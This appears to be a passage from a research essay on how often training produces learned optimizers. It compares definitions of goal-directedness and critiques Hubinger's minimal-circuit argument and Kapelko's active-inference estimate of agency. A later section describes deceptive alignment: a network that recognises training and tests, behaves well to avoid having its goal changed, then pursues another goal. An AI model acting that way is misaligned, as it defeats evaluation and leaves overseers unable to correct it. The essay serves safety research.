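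These arguments compare different ways of producing much the same behaviour, such as storing answers and working them out. Under a behavioural definition, either both are optimizers or neither is, so the comparison can support a conclusion about prevalence only if the definition refers to internals. Compression might still affect behaviour indirectly, since a network that searches for answers and one that stores them may respond differently to situations that weren't in their training.

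Even under the internal-search definition, compactness is a reason to expect learned optimizers only if search is shorter than every other compact method, including good heuristics, and not just shorter than a lookup table. For example, the grandmaster-level chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has no search program, yet it is far smaller than a table of its training positions.

Arguments about minimal circuits have a similar gap. A minimal circuit is the smallest Boolean circuit, or network of logic gates, that solves a given problem. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on computation to work against search, and they offered the "speculative conjecture" that a minimal circuit can't be a learned optimizer.

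If so, developers might avoid some dangerous systems by penalizing computation heavily enough. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued that this wouldn't be reliable. Suppose the smallest circuit that solves some set of tasks works by training a model on the data it receives and then running that model, and that the model behaves deceptively on one of the tasks. Hubinger combines the tasks into one larger task, which begins by selecting one of them at random. A circuit solves the combined task to a given average standard exactly when it solves the original set to that standard, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The combined task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

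The argument is valid, but it depends on the assumption that the smallest circuit searches for a model. Hubinger granted in the post that a lookup table would probably be smaller than a learning algorithm when there are few tasks, but the table grows with every added task, while the algorithm doesn't. If the algorithm takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 10,000, the table is smaller for fewer than 100 tasks and larger for more than 100.

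A commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't have the right policies built in, instead of having to find them. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He would be surprised if the fastest method weren't something like gradient descent, which moves downhill step by step. The commenter agreed that a table would do worse if there were infinitely many inputs, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning. People use learning when they don't know enough to write the heuristics down, and a minimal circuit doesn't have that problem.

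Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use the assumption about search or anything specific to deception. It would work equally well for any other property that a test could detect, so we can't learn from it how often minimal circuits search.

Training changes a network in small steps rather than looking for the smallest circuit. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a search algorithm may be hard to reach this way if most of it has to be in place before it improves performance. Xu and Rivera cite a 2016 study of residual networks, a common design in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The study found that training mostly adjusts short paths through the network and hardly affects long ones. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence against search, which seems to need long chains of reasoning.

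However, at least one trained network does seem to search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and found several counterparts of classic search methods inside it. The network's activity represents, for each square, which direction the player or a box should move from there. It builds plans by bidirectional search, extending paths from both the start and the goal. Recurrent networks reuse the same layers and carry intermediate results forward, which Hubinger and colleagues had expected to favour search.

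This is good evidence that at least one trained network searches internally. But researchers chose Sokoban because it rewards planning, so we can't infer from one network that plays it how common search is elsewhere. Nobody appears to have looked for search in a representative sample of trained networks.

### Five systems and four definitions

The next table compares five kinds of system that all do well on the same difficult task. It assumes that the goal has a short description and that the observer doesn't count the computation needed to plan how to reach that goal.

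| System | Searches internally? | Does a goal compress its behaviour? | MEG towards the task | Adapts when its actions have new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of optimal moves | No | Yes | High | No |
| Policy network without search | No | Yes | High | Not in general |
| Explicit planner | Yes | Yes | High | Only if it updates its world model |
| Model that learns in context | Depends on how it learns | Yes, once it has learned | High, once it has learned | Yes, if each round counts as a trial |
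| Training process with its product | Yes, though perhaps only in training | Yes | High | Yes |

The table leaves out the definition based on whether beliefs and goals can be consistently attributed to a system. Every deterministic system has at least one consistent interpretation, so prevalence is 100 per cent unless the observer restricts the interpretations.

If the lookup table and the planner make the same moves, every purely behavioural measure must give them the same score. Xu and Rivera found something similar with a simulated taxi when they compared policies from tree search with policies that took the highest-rated action in a table of learned values. They expected the search policies to look more goal-directed, but their classifiers rated the two about equally, with less confidence about the search policies. The comparison wasn't clean, because the search used the same tables to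 simulate what would happen next.

MEG and the causal definition can rank systems in opposite orders. One mouse on the ice repeats its last choice if it found cheese and switches if it didn't. It chooses the better side 70 per cent of the time, wherever that side is, so its MEG is only 0.08 per choice. A mouse that always goes right has a MEG of 0.69 per choice as long as the right-hand side is better. Only the first mouse is an agent under the causal definition.

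### Competence and boundaries

Success on a hard task makes a high MEG almost automatic. Suppose that random behaviour succeeds with probability r and a trained system succeeds with probability p. If the goal is simply to succeed, the system's MEG in a Markov decision process is at least

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This is the average evidence against chance that the results alone provide per attempt. The individual choices can add to it but not reduce it. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, which again gives 0.19.

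For systems that succeed nine times in ten, the minimum score is 0.37 if random behaviour succeeds half the time, 3.8 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 12.1 if it succeeds once in a million. These minimums are the same whether the system searches, uses heuristics or looks up its moves.

With a moderate fixed cut-off, nearly every network that does well on a hard task therefore counts as goal-directed towards it. The number of chess networks that count as pursuing victory is then about the same as the number that play well. A cut-off relative to the highest possible score can give a different result. If the task involves 100 choices among four moves, the maximum is about 139, so a score of 12.1 is only 9 per cent of the maximum. A system can win reliably and still score low on this scale if there are many ways to win.

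Among all possible policies, however, high scores can be rare by definition. Xu and Rivera score a policy by how many times more likely it is to result from optimizing a random reward than from choosing a policy at random. The average of this ratio over all policies is 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. At most one policy in a hundred can therefore score 100 or more, whatever the environment. We can't infer from this how often training produces such policies.

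A behavioural count is more informative when the goal is one nobody intended. We already know that most successful maze networks reach the exit in training, but we may not know how many will follow a green arrow that points away from the exit. That number depends on more than competence, and it is closer to what safety researchers want to know.

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, the number of agents depends mostly on where the observer draws the boundary. Suppose developers successfully train 1,000 networks and freeze them, and none can learn in context. No network is an agent by itself, but each is part of one if the observer includes the training, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Widening the boundary raises the share of networks counted from zero to 100 per cent without any new evidence about them. The wider boundary is wrong for counting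 *learned* optimizers, because the adaptation may come entirely from the training.

Researchers could get an intermediate figure from models that learn in context by changing what a command does and counting how many models adapt. They would still have to specify the size of the change, how long the models have to adapt and what counts as a trial.

### Whether behaviour can answer "how likely?"

Under a behavioural definition, researchers can estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing how the networks work. They could train 200 maze networks from different random starting points, test them in larger mazes where the green arrow is far from the exit, and count how many go to the arrow. If 60 do, the estimated probability is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Hubinger argued on AXRP that a behavioural definition makes it much harder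 to say how likely training is to produce an optimizer. His claim is wrong if it means that such a definition can't give an answer at all.

But this estimate applies only to that training process and that kind of maze. Hubinger wanted to predict what other training processes would produce, including ones nobody has run yet. He thought this required knowing which internals each process favours.

Arguments from simplicity can also apply to behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. A function can be simple in how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever algorithm computes it. A researcher could ask whether "go to the arrow" is a simpler rule than "go to the exit" without asking whether either network searches. The mechanistic approach also depends on facts that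 nobody has established, such as how complicated a search algorithm is when a neural network implements it and how easily gradient descent can find one. Looking inside networks may eventually give better predictions, but so far neither approach has produced a general estimate.

Hubinger's example of **deceptive alignment** is a better reason to examine a network's internals. A network whose goal is to reach green arrows recognises that it is in training, so it goes to the exit for now to keep training from changing its goal. If all 200 networks did this and could also recognise the researchers' test, the behavioural estimate would be zero, although they would all go to the arrow later. A definition that covers behaviour in all circumstances would still classify them correctly, but the researchers can only test some circumstances.

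Continuing to train a network while people use it doesn't solve the problem either. Hubinger pointed out that the network has to respond to each new input before anyone can correct the response. Correcting it afterwards is usually good enough, but not if a single mistake could do irreversible harm. Standard statistical guarantees don't solve this, because they generally assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice the world keeps changing, and even today's date is new to the network.

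### An estimate from active inference

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, concludes that agentic functions are extremely rare among all possible functions but that agency will probably emerge when developers train large models. These claims are consistent because they concern different populations. Good chess networks, for example, are rare among all possible networks but common among those trained to play chess. The problems with the paper's argument are in its definition of agency and its calculations.

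Active inference is a theory on which organisms learn and act so as to keep surprise low. Kapelko defines an agent as a system that minimizes

A = α L_curiosity + β L_empowerment + γ L_mesa,

where α, β and γ are weights. The curiosity term measures how badly the system predicts what it observes. The empowerment term measures how much its actions can influence what it observes later. For a mouse that can reliably reach either of two squares, empowerment is 0.69 nats, and for one that lands on a random square whatever it does, it is 0. The last term covers the goals of any inner optimizers. In support of the definition, Kapelko takes six goals that would be useful for almost any purpose, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and finds that each fits under curiosity or empowerment.

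The formula doesn't match this description. Kapelko says that agents maximize empowerment, but the formula adds empowerment to a loss that agents minimize. Unless β is negative, which Kapelko never states, an ideal agent would be one that can predict everything and influence nothing, something like a mouse in a sealed, featureless box. Kapelko also describes a curious agent as looking for situations it predicts poorly, but the formula penalizes the agent for being in them.

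Kapelko's definition also picks out different systems from the internal-search definition. Kapelko describes a mesa-optimizer as a function close to the ideal agentic one. A network that searches for routes to red objects is a learned optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it needn't be curious or try to gain influence, so it may not be one under Kapelko's.

To estimate how rare agentic functions are, Kapelko considers all reward functions that assign a number between 0 and M to each of n inputs. A function counts as agentic if it is within ε of the ideal function at every input. The share of such functions is about

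(2ε/M)ⁿ.

With M = 1, ε = 0.05 and ten inputs, this is one in ten billion. But the calculation doesn't use any property of the ideal function. If we replaced that function with a list of random numbers, just as few functions would be close to the list. The result reflects the large number of possible functions, so it isn't evidence about agency.

It also excludes many functions that would lead to the same behaviour as the ideal one, such as the same rewards halved. Later in the paper, Kapelko proposes measuring agency with STARC, a family of metrics unaffected by such differences, but doesn't use it in the rarity estimate.

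Kapelko then sets ε to 10⁻³⁶⁰, which reduces the share in the ten-input example to about 10⁻³⁵⁹⁷. This value comes from a theorem about the minimum size of a network that approximates a smooth function to within ε. If the network has L layers, it needs at least on the order of

ε^(−1/(2(L − 2)))

parameters. Kapelko takes a network with 20 layers and 10 billion parameters and treats the minimum as exact. But the theorem only limits how accurate such a network could possibly be, and a real one may be far less accurate. The network's accuracy also has no bearing on how close a function must be to the ideal to count as agentic. Kapelko's prediction that agentic functions will become even rarer as models improve comes from using ε for both.

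The argument that agency will nevertheless emerge relies on A being smooth and convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that training can minimize it quickly. The paper claims to have shown that A is convex, but it argues only that A is smooth. Correcting the sign of empowerment makes convexity harder to defend. For the mouse on the ice, empowerment is 0.69 if the mouse always moves as intended or always slips, and 0 if it slips half the time. The graph of empowerment against the chance of slipping is therefore a valley, and reversing the sign turns it into a hill with a low point at each end. Even if a loss is convex in a network's predictions, it usually isn't convex in the parameters that training adjusts.

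Kapelko also cites a result that some algorithms converge much faster when the best solution is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Kapelko applies this to reinforcement learning because its rewards are often sparse, but these are different kinds of sparsity. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, but a network that plays it well may need nearly all its parameters.

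Training minimizes the loss that developers choose, such as the error in predicting the next word, rather than A. Fast convergence on A would show that developers who trained a system to minimize A would soon succeed. For agency to emerge in other systems, doing well on ordinary tasks would also have to lower A. This is the most important step in the argument, and Kapelko doesn't show it. The paper therefore gives no usable estimate of how common agents are among trained networks, even under its own definition.
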